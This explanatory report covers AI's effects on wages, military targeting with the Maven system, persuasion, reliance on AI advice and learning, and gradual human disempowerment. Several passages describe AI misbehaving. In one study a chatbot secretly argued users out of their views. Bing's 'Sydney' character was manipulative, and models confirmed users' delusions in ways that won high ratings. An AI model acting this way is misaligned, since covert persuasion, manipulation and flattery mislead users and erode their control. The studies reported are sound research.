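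This depends on computing staying scarce relative to demand, and growing supply and better software both make it less scarce. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price than that of the previous versions. But companies might want more and more computing as AI becomes more useful, so its price could rise even while supply grows quickly.

A second reply is that people sometimes want a human to do the work. Chess fans pay to watch grandmasters even though a phone app can beat them, and many parents would probably prefer a human teacher for a small child. The cap doesn't apply to this work, because an AI can't supply what the buyer wants. The amount of such work is hard to predict. If millions of displaced office workers moved into teaching and care, wages there would fall unless demand grew too.

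Optimists can also point out that living standards depend on prices as well as pay. If AI makes most goods and services much cheaper, a low wage could buy more than a high one does today. This would apply less to things AI can't make more of, such as land in a popular city, and rent is a large part of many people's budgets.

The strongest reply for the next few years is that AI can still do only parts of most jobs, and automating one part can raise the value of the rest. David Autor and Neil Thompson, whose work both the payroll and MIT studies cite, argue that the effect on pay depends on which part is automated. A lawyer who no longer has to format documents has more time for advice that clients pay well for. If AI gives the advice and the lawyer only formats it, many more people can do the job and its pay will probably fall.

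The optimists are probably right about experienced workers in the near future, and the flat pay and steady employment in the ADP data are consistent with that. Their long-run case is weaker because it depends on computing staying scarce, demand for human work being large, or some important tasks remaining beyond AI. Any of these may hold, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee any of them.

### What to watch

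Trouble should appear first in entry-level hiring for jobs exposed to AI, because a company can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) publishes a monthly dashboard of employment by age and AI exposure, based on ADP payroll records. Hiring rates would be a better guide than employment alone, since employment also changes when people leave. The figures need to be compared with those for people of the same age in less exposed jobs, or an ordinary recession will look like an effect of AI.

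*Wages relative to computing cost* would show how close the cap is. The measure should be the price of a person's work divided by the full cost of an equally good AI result, including failed attempts and checking. When this ratio is above 1, a buyer who cares only about the result saves money by choosing AI. In the rough calculation for the Remote Labor Index, which leaves out the cost of checking, the ratio rose from about 0.7 with Fable 5 to 1.7 with Fable 5.2.

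An average success rate can overstate how much money AI saves if AI succeeds mainly at cheap projects. Mazeika and colleagues propose measuring autoflation, the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of a fixed bundle of projects when each goes to the cheapest worker, human or AI, that can do it. Suppose one project costs $100 and another $900, and AI can do only the first, for $20. AI has automated half the projects, but the bundle's cost falls by only 8%. Autoflation still overstates AI's savings because it leaves out money spent on failed attempts.

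*Labor's share of income*, the part of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits, covers the whole economy but reacts slowly. It can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weaker competition between companies. Statisticians should report it alongside real wages, because a falling share has very different consequences when workers' pay is rising than when it is shrinking.

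## Choosing military targets with AI

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that people always make the final decision on whether to engage a target, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. But AI now prepares these decisions so quickly that the people who approve them may not have time to judge them.

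### From sensor to strike

The Pentagon's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of a 2017 program to bring AI into military use, and more than 100,000 personnel now use it, as Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington research center, describes how it works:

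1. Maven combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024, the version for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources.
2. Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst checks the label and can select the object as a target.
4. An algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons available, taking account of distance, fuel and time to strike.
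5. A user chooses one, orders the strike and watches its effects through the same sensors.

People make decisions at steps 3 and 5, but checking a label is much easier than judging a target. A model can label a building correctly even if nobody has checked who uses it. Militaries also use intelligence databases to plan many strikes on fixed sites in advance, so a mistake can enter the process long before a camera records anything.

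At the start of the war on Iran, Maven's language features ran on Anthropic's Claude. Analysts could ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. CSIS quotes an anonymous official who credits language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision.

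### How long a review can take

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before the system existed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total had reached 13,000 after a month.

A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. That sounds too fast for anyone to have examined them properly, but reviewers can work in parallel:

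reviewers working at any moment = targets per hour × hours per review

A thousand targets a day is about 42 an hour. If one person reviews each target for half an hour, about 21 reviewers have to be working at any moment, or 63 in total across three eight-hour shifts. If three specialists each spend half an hour on every target, the total rises to about 190, which is still a small staff for a war.

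Reviewing planned targets takes even fewer people, because the work can start before the war. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which three people could complete in about a month of ordinary working days.

The pace is a much bigger problem if one commander must also approve every target. A commander working 24 hours without a break would have 86 seconds for each one, and in practice would be deciding whether to trust the people who prepared the list.

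Whether the reviews were more than a formality depends on how many people did them, what information they had and whether they could refuse a target, so the number of strikes alone doesn't settle the question. The number of reviewers for the Iranian targets is not public, but earlier exercises give some reason for concern. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. If 20 people each worked an eight-hour shift and together handled 1,000 targets a day, each target would get less than ten minutes of one person's time, including choosing weapons and giving orders.

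### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media have given higher figures.

Experts commissioned by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. They ruled out a stray missile and damage from an attack on the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

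If the experts are right about the point of impact, the mistake was in choosing the target. American military databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility although it had been operating as a school, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the mistake:

- *Commanders ignored warnings.* Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July, cites sources who said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Two of them said the reason was "expediency". The warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.
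- *People, not AI, were to blame.* Former military officials and others familiar with the operation gave this account to the news site Semafor, as Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) relates.
- *Maven recommended the site.* Bloomberg reported this, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a person had made the final decision.
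- *The software was not at fault.* Palantir says there is no evidence that it was. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported both this denial and a finding by Pentagon investigators that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting had contributed to the strike.
- *A human decides.* Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

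An investigator outside Cooper's command reportedly submitted a first version of the findings in April, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. For now, the public must rely mostly on anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift blame toward or away from the software.

Still, most of these accounts are compatible. Maven could have recommended the school because a database listed it as a military site, and a commander could then have approved the target despite a warning. Palantir could also be right that its software worked as designed, since a program that correctly processes an outdated record can recommend a school as a target.

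If the CNN account is accurate, people chose not to check after a machine prompted them to, which doesn't fit the usual picture of automation bias. Commanders had the authority to hold back the target but were rushing to supply targets at the start of the war.

They probably also had time to check, at least for this target, because a school doesn't move. Half an hour with recent satellite images might have been enough to raise doubts. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

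Reviewing a strike can only help prevent later mistakes, since nobody can reverse the strike itself. Intelligence analysts normally study a notable strike in three stages. Cohen reported that they had completed the first two within a week of the Minab strike, but that by early July the military had not ordered the third and most thorough stage. One official said a separate investigation was meant to replace that stage. But sources said only a handful of officers could see what investigators had learned from interviews, so commanders who were still ordering strikes may not have benefited from the findings.

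The military has since changed Maven in dozens of ways, according to The Yeshiva World. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Officers must also follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still can't correct the underlying databases, so an outdated record stays until someone updates it.

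### When there really is no time

Adding reviewers helps when there are many decisions, but not when a single decision has to be made within a minute. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defense missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both of its crew. The British Ministry of Defence's accident report (2004) found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as a missile designed to attack radars. The device that should have identified the jet as friendly had probably failed, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

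Ten days later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Patriot System Performance* (2005), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense against a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 there were far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles in the sky. The board recommended giving operators more control, with new displays and training to support it.

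The board also pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties over an area with about 60 Patriot units. That gave the units possibly millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. If the chance of a fatal mistake is one in a million per encounter, two million encounters would produce two fatal mistakes on average. An operator who trusted the system would almost always have been right, which is partly why the exceptions were hard to notice.

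A Patriot crew that waits too long to fire may be killed by the incoming missile. The school in Minab posed no such threat. A planner could have removed one doubtful building from the list without delaying the other strikes or losing the surprise of hitting many sites at once.

### The military case for speed

Speed can matter a great deal against a moving target. A missile launcher can fire and drive away within minutes, so it may be gone if the military takes an hour to find it and approve it as a target. Cooper argued that AI helps leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the claim that AI can turn hours or even days of work into seconds.

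Faster software could also leave more time for judgment. CSIS reports that Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analyzing it. If Maven reduced collection to half their time, they would have nearly 17 times as much time for analysis. But a commander could instead use the saved time to cut staff or strike more targets.

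AI might also catch mistakes that people miss, because a program can compare every target with the latest images without getting tired. People have made terrible errors without modern AI. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. After Minab, a system that flags a school in a military database would be useful.

So far, there is little public evidence that AI has reduced targeting errors. The 20-person exercise is evidence of productivity but doesn't show how often the targets were right. In one of the few published comparisons of accuracy, army analysts could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was right about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow (Katrina Manson, *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, Bloomberg, 2024). That comparison is old and the software has almost certainly improved since, but recognizing a tank is also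 easier than working out what a building is used for.

Even a more accurate system could lead to more mistakes if the military uses it to strike more targets. Suppose 2% of 100 targets are wrong without AI, and 1% of 1,000 are wrong with it. The error rate has halved, but the number of wrong targets has risen from two to ten. This comparison is fair if the list grew because Maven made it easy to add targets, but not if the military would have struck the same 1,000 targets anyway, only more slowly.

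Steven Feldstein, a former US official who studies technology and conflict, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of Iranian targets was mostly exhausted, yet the war continued into November. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, so they don't get them. In Lewis's experience, civilian casualties often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies current practice can make the same mistakes faster.

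### Measuring the review

Users select targets and order strikes within Maven, so the military could record much of what it needs to judge whether human review is working.

*Review time per decision* is the time a person spends examining a target, not counting the time the target waits in a queue. The average can be misleading. If reviewers spend one minute on each of 900 targets and five hours on each of the other 100, the average is about 31 minutes, even though 90% of the targets got only one minute. The military should report the median and the share of targets reviewed in less than, say, five minutes. It should also report planned and urgent targets separately, because a one-minute decision is much easier to defend when the target is about to fire.

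The *refusal rate* is the share of proposed targets that reviewers reject or send back for more checks. If they refuse none of 1,000 targets, their underlying refusal rate is probably below 0.3%. Either the list is extremely good or the reviewers are approving whatever they see. Exercise organizers can help distinguish the two by adding known civilian sites to the list and counting how many the reviewers catch. As with doctors, it also matters whether the refusals are correct. After Minab, the military should also count how often someone approves a target without resolving a warning about it.

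The third indicator is the *share of reviews that use independent information*, such as a new satellite image that the system did not use. Suppose ten of 1,000 targets are wrong because the database is out of date. Reviewers who consult only that database will probably miss all ten, however long they spend. Reviewers who have recent images and can recognize a civilian site 80% of the time will catch about eight. The age of the newest evidence a reviewer saw would be simple to record with each approval. For a site that had become a school, it might have mattered more than how long the review took.

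## Persuasion, advice and learning in everyday use

A military planner who doubts Maven's advice can at least ask another analyst. More than a billion people now use AI, and most of them have nobody to review what it tells them about their health, relationships or politics. If the AI knows more than they do, or argues better, they may struggle to notice when its advice is wrong.

### Debating champions against AI

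In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against people who are unusually good at changing minds. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted about a non-political topic.

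The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, all semifinalists or better at a major international competition and four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still beat them, along with every other group:

| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
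| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

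AI's lead seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved.

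Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was false.

In the last experiment, AI and 18 canvassers from a fundraising company asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised an extra 21 pence per person and the canvassers an extra 7, so AI was about three times as effective. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 12 pence. Canvassers normally talk to people rather than type, and the experiments don't show which would be more effective face to face.

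Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later. AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be due to chance. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

People in such experiments are paid to sit through an argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when they aren't. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. It did this for eight weeks without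 telling them. Another group used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of hidden arguments moved it by 1 point, which could be due to chance. On a finer scale combining three questions, the hidden arguments had a barely detectable effect of 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 for the open conversation.

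Part of the reason is that the hidden arguments often never reached anyone. The average effect on a group is roughly

share of people reached × effect on each person reached

About 40% of the users in the hidden group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. Velez and colleagues estimate that the instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on each person reached, which is still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. So the tenfold difference combines a factor of two, because many users never heard the argument, with a factor of five, because the arguments were weaker. The hidden remarks were typically 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation, and some of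 their effect may have faded before the final survey.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured the ability to persuade, and by that measure people have fallen behind AI, at least in text. Velez and colleagues came closer to measuring influence, which also depends on whether anyone listens. In one week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

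A small effect could still matter in a close vote. Suppose 40% of voters use a chatbot that shifts their support for a proposal by one percentage point. Overall support rises by 0.4 points, enough to turn 49.7% into 50.1%. A company might have more influence than the chatbot in this experiment did by arguing harder or on more topics. But users who got the hidden arguments already rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Outsiders could also catch the company by regularly asking its chatbot the same questions and checking whether the answers change.

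### Letting AI decide what to think

People also hand over their judgment without any company trying to take it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave people less in charge of their own lives:

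| What the user hands over | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about the world | The AI confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user |
| Values | The user routinely leaves moral judgments to the AI |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions, in different parts of life, to the AI |

One Claude model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three. Its ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it counts as agreement if a person rated a case severe and the model rated it moderate.

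Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of conversations about software.

These figures count conversations that *could* mislead someone. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, that they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI had written and then regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following an AI's advice may not return to tell it.

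The AI seldom invented the false beliefs. More often, users looked for confirmation of them, got it, and built on it. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to mislead got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were above average even when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but below average when they had acted on advice and regretted it.

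A company that trained its AI to maximize these ratings might therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues found that a scoring model of the kind used in training did little to encourage or discourage such answers. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations during 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the AI, the users or the mix of conversations being rated had changed.

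People can follow advice without losing control. Most patients who follow a doctor's orders, for example, would say they are still in control. The study covers only one company's product. It also looks at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether someone who asks Claude what to text a boyfriend is asking it about everything months later.

### Accepting wrong answers

Conversations about values may have no right answer to compare with the AI's, but experiments can use factual questions that do. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning problems designed to have a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some problems and wrong on others. In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 when it was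 wrong, compared with people working alone. Consulting it also made people more confident, even after errors.

Relying on AI this much can be sensible. If the chatbot continued to raise accuracy by 25 points when it was right and lower it by 15 points when it was wrong, access to it would help on average as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time (0.375 × 25 = 0.625 × 15). A chatbot that was right nine times out of ten would raise accuracy by 21 points on average, though people would be more likely to get the tenth question right alone.

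People also seem to lose track of what they don't know when they can ask AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports experiments that asked people about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could ask it. In another, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

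A ten-cent penalty for wrong answers and a reminder before every question helped a little. With both in place, people with AI declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, but people without it declined 41% of the time. Newer models often got most of these questions right, so the experiments show how bad advice affects people, but not how often they get it.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that users trust an AI less for always being wrong only if they learn the right answers. Participants discussed a series of difficult two-choice questions with an AI that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that had always been right. Without that feedback, the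 AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right was no more persuasive.

These questions were hard enough that most people had little to go on besides the AI's argument. The same is true of much everyday advice, and mistakes can take a long time to show up. Someone who takes bad advice about a pension may not find out for 30 years.

### Practicing with a chatbot

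Students do get feedback from exams, but by then they may have done months of homework with AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, tested how GPT-4 affects learning. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish high school had four 90-minute math sessions in the fall of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

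KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports on students who practiced alone, with an ordinary chatbot, or with a version that gave hints instead of answers. Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those working alone, but scored 17% lower on a later test without AI. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127% more problems than those working alone and did about as well as them on the test.

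If students working alone solved 20 worksheet problems, those with the chatbot would have solved about 30 and those with the tutor about 45. On a test where the students who had worked alone scored 60, the chatbot group would have scored 50 and the tutor group about 60. A teacher who saw only the worksheets would have wrongly concluded that the chatbot and tutor groups had learned more.

Bastani and colleagues think students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch", much as some of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment let AI do the whole task. Students with AI were too optimistic about what they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The tutoring version avoided the harm, but although students who used it did better in practice sessions, their test scores didn't improve.

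This study covered one school and used a model that is now old. A better model would make fewer mistakes in its explanations, but it would also be more tempting to copy from. Other research has similar findings but is not conclusive. Stanford's *AI is in nearly every classroom* cites a 2026 OECD report that found students often do better work with AI, but the gains often disappear, and sometimes reverse, when they lose access to it.

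Good evidence on AI in schools is scarce. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review that Stanford's AI Hub for Education published in November, found 52 studies that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in March. That is only about 3% of the 1,686 papers in the underlying research collection at the end of June, as counted by Walker, Fesler and colleagues. They summarize the March findings as mixed when students used AI and more promising when teachers did.

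Most of the studies can't show what happens over a school career. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) noted in the March edition of *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* that much of the research looked at short-term results, sometimes from a single 20-minute session. Only five of the student studies added since then took place in American schools, and Stanford's AI Hub for Education warns against applying the findings to American schools in general.

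### A model of people and AI changing each other

With no long-term data to go on, some researchers have turned to mathematics. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, describe a person with two numbers on an IQ-like scale, where the average is 100. *X* is reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and *Y* is accumulated knowledge. Without AI, they change each year at these rates:

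change in *X* = 8.37 − 0.244 *X* + 0.125 *Y*

change in *Y* = 2.13 − 0.155 *Y* + 0.161 *X*

The minus signs mean that both abilities fade unless something maintains them. The last term in each line represents how one ability supports the other, since reasoning helps a person learn and knowledge helps a person reason. Both abilities stay constant when *X* is about 88 and *Y* is about 105, values meant to represent a person of about 60.

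A third number represents AI's capability. As it rises relative to the person's, AI gradually changes the four numbers multiplied by *X* and *Y*. This effect is at 8% of full strength when AI is 54% as capable as the person, 50% when they are equally capable, and 94% when AI is twice as capable. Under the model's assumptions, AI can also become more capable if people reason better and know more.

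The result depends on which of the four numbers AI changes, and in which direction. Suppose that at full strength it would make reasoning fade 50% faster, but would also help people turn reasoning into knowledge:

| AI's boost to learning at full strength | Change in reasoning | Change in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −5.8 | −4.1 |
| 70% | −2.1 | +3.4 |
| 120% | +2.3 | +12.2 |

Knowledge rises if the boost to learning is proportionally larger than the damage to reasoning. For reasoning to rise too, the boost has to be about 1.9 times as large as the damage, because reasoning benefits only through the extra knowledge.

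The model can also have a tipping point. If AI weakens the link from reasoning to knowledge, both decline gradually as AI improves, until the balance point disappears and they keep falling. If AI changes only this link, a tipping point requires AI's effect at full strength to be at least 1.23 times the size of the link. Better reasoning would then make people lose knowledge, which is hard to believe. In another version of the model, reasoning swings between about 9 and 43 on the IQ-like scale every 31 years. Jolakoski and colleagues present these swings as something the equations allow, not as a forecast.

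No data support the model's most important numbers, the values for AI's effects on people's abilities. Jolakoski and colleagues chose a range of values because they know of no record that follows people's abilities through years of AI use. One of the longer studies they review followed 54 adults through three essay-writing sessions over four months. They also assume the shape of the curve for AI's growing effect and that people and AI can be placed on one scale. The model puts AI at 54% of human capability on that scale, based on test scores from 2025. Everyone in the model is the same, so it can't represent a class in which some students copy and others ask for hints.

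The model is useful mainly for showing what to measure. Whether AI leaves people better or worse off depends on whether they still reason while they learn, and the Turkish experiment suggests that software design can affect whether they do.

### What about calculators?

People have worried about thinking tools before, but calculators and search engines don't seem to have made people less able overall. The classroom studies mentioned earlier found that students who used calculators got better at mathematics. Sharma and colleagues don't count people as disempowered if they forget how to navigate by the stars once they have GPS.

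A lower score on an unaided test may be acceptable if a person with AI reliably makes better decisions than the same person did without it. The benefit can be large, as with the 25-point gain in Shaw and Nave's experiment.

But a calculator leaves the user to decide what to calculate and what the result means. Shaw and Nave distinguish this kind of outsourcing from "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's judgment as their own with little scrutiny. Wharton Executive Education (2026) adds that no earlier tool let people hand over their thinking on any question at any moment. Search engines came closer to this than calculators, but they traditionally returned several pages that might disagree, and the user had to choose between them.

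Calculators are almost never wrong, so it hardly matters if their users can't do long division. AI is wrong often enough to need checking, and checking an argument takes much the same skill as making one. The comparison will get stronger as AI becomes more reliable, but it's weakest for questions of value, where reliability is hard even to define.

### Testing people without AI, year after year

Evidence is missing on how the ability to reason without AI changes over time in heavy and light users. Researchers would need to test the same people every year without AI, both on what they know and on unfamiliar problems. Some questions should allow "I don't know" as an answer, because people may get worse at judging what they know before they lose the knowledge itself.

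Researchers should compare how much each group's scores change, since heavy users may differ from light users to begin with. If heavy users go from 104 to 103 and light users from 98 to 99, the heavy users still score higher, but they have lost two points relative to the light users. This comparison also accounts for aging and for practice from taking similar tests repeatedly, as long as these affect both groups equally.

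A few thousand participants would be enough for the study, allowing for people who drop out. If scores a few years apart have a correlation of 0.8, about 630 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.5 points on an IQ scale.

Showing that AI caused the difference would be harder, because people whose reasoning is already slipping may turn to AI more. Researchers could pay a randomly chosen group to go without AI for part of each week, although METR's trouble recruiting programmers suggests that many would refuse. They should also test everyone *with* AI, to see whether any loss of unaided ability comes with better results overall. They would need to start soon, while there are still enough light users to compare with.

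## Whether these gaps could add up to a loss of human control

A society can usually live with one of these gaps if people can correct the damage by other means. Voters can support taxes on companies that replace their workers, journalists can expose a government's careless use of AI, and consumers can abandon a chatbot that misleads them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that even if every AI system does what its owner asks, AI could weaken all these remedies together, until people no longer have much say in what happens to them.

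### Why economies, cultures and states serve people

The argument starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also do it without trying, because all three have always needed human work and thought to run. Kulveit and colleagues believe this unintentional influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

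About 60% of US GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most people earn money by working and spend it on things they want, so companies make those things. If AI does the work, less money reaches ordinary people, and companies have less reason to produce for them. Few companies could avoid this shift alone, because one that requires human approval for every decision may lose business to a faster rival. Employers and students may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would make AI more necessary later.

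Culture has also depended on people, so an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. This limited the harm it could do, but the limit weakens if AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates. An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models later took on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

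States have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and many extended schooling and political rights partly for that reason. "Rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar income, depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Even a dictator needs police officers to carry out orders, and the officers can refuse. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove that check.

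The sources of government revenue could shift in the same way. In the earlier example, workers' pay stayed at $60 while their share of national income fell from 60% to 6%. If the government taxes all income at the same rate, workers' share of its revenue falls by the same amount.

### How one loss could lead to another

The government could remedy this by sharing out the new wealth. If it pays those workers $40 a year, they have more money than before, but they now depend on the government for a large part of their income, while the government hardly depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people have restored their economic position by relying more on the state, which AI is also changing.

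One part of society can also influence another in ways that don't favor the public. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape laws and attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same, and each political success would bring them more money for the next campaign.

Losses that reinforce each other can still level off. Suppose each point of influence that people lose over the economy leads them to lose half a point over the state, and vice versa. An initial loss of 10 points over the economy then grows to about 13, with a loss of about 7 over the state, and stops there. If each point lost leads to a further loss of 0.9 points instead of half a point, the losses level off at about 53 and 47. At 1 point or more, the losses keep growing. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think such links exist, but leave open where the tipping points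 are.

In the milder outcome they describe, people stay rich but lose their say in how society uses its resources. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and even necessities become unaffordable, which could end in human extinction. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher they quote, estimated a 50% chance of extinction through a gradual handover, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. This is his personal estimate and isn't derived from their argument.

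The weakest step in the argument is from needing people less to serving them less. Most pensioners no longer work, yet many democracies treat them well because they vote. Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that younger workers protect pensioners because they expect to retire themselves, and that Norway was already a democracy and still taxes its citizens. Still, these examples suggest that voting can protect people who contribute little to the economy, at least while institutions are strong. No country's whole population has been in that position, so it is unknown whether voting could protect everyone.

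### What could be measured

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for each part of society. For the economy, they want statisticians to track labor's share of GDP, AI's share of GDP as a separate category, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. Labor's share is already an official statistic, and in the US it had been stable for over a century. AI's share would need a new definition, because national accounts count software income as capital income. Google's figure for code changes that need human input is a small step toward measuring who makes decisions, but it covers only one company.

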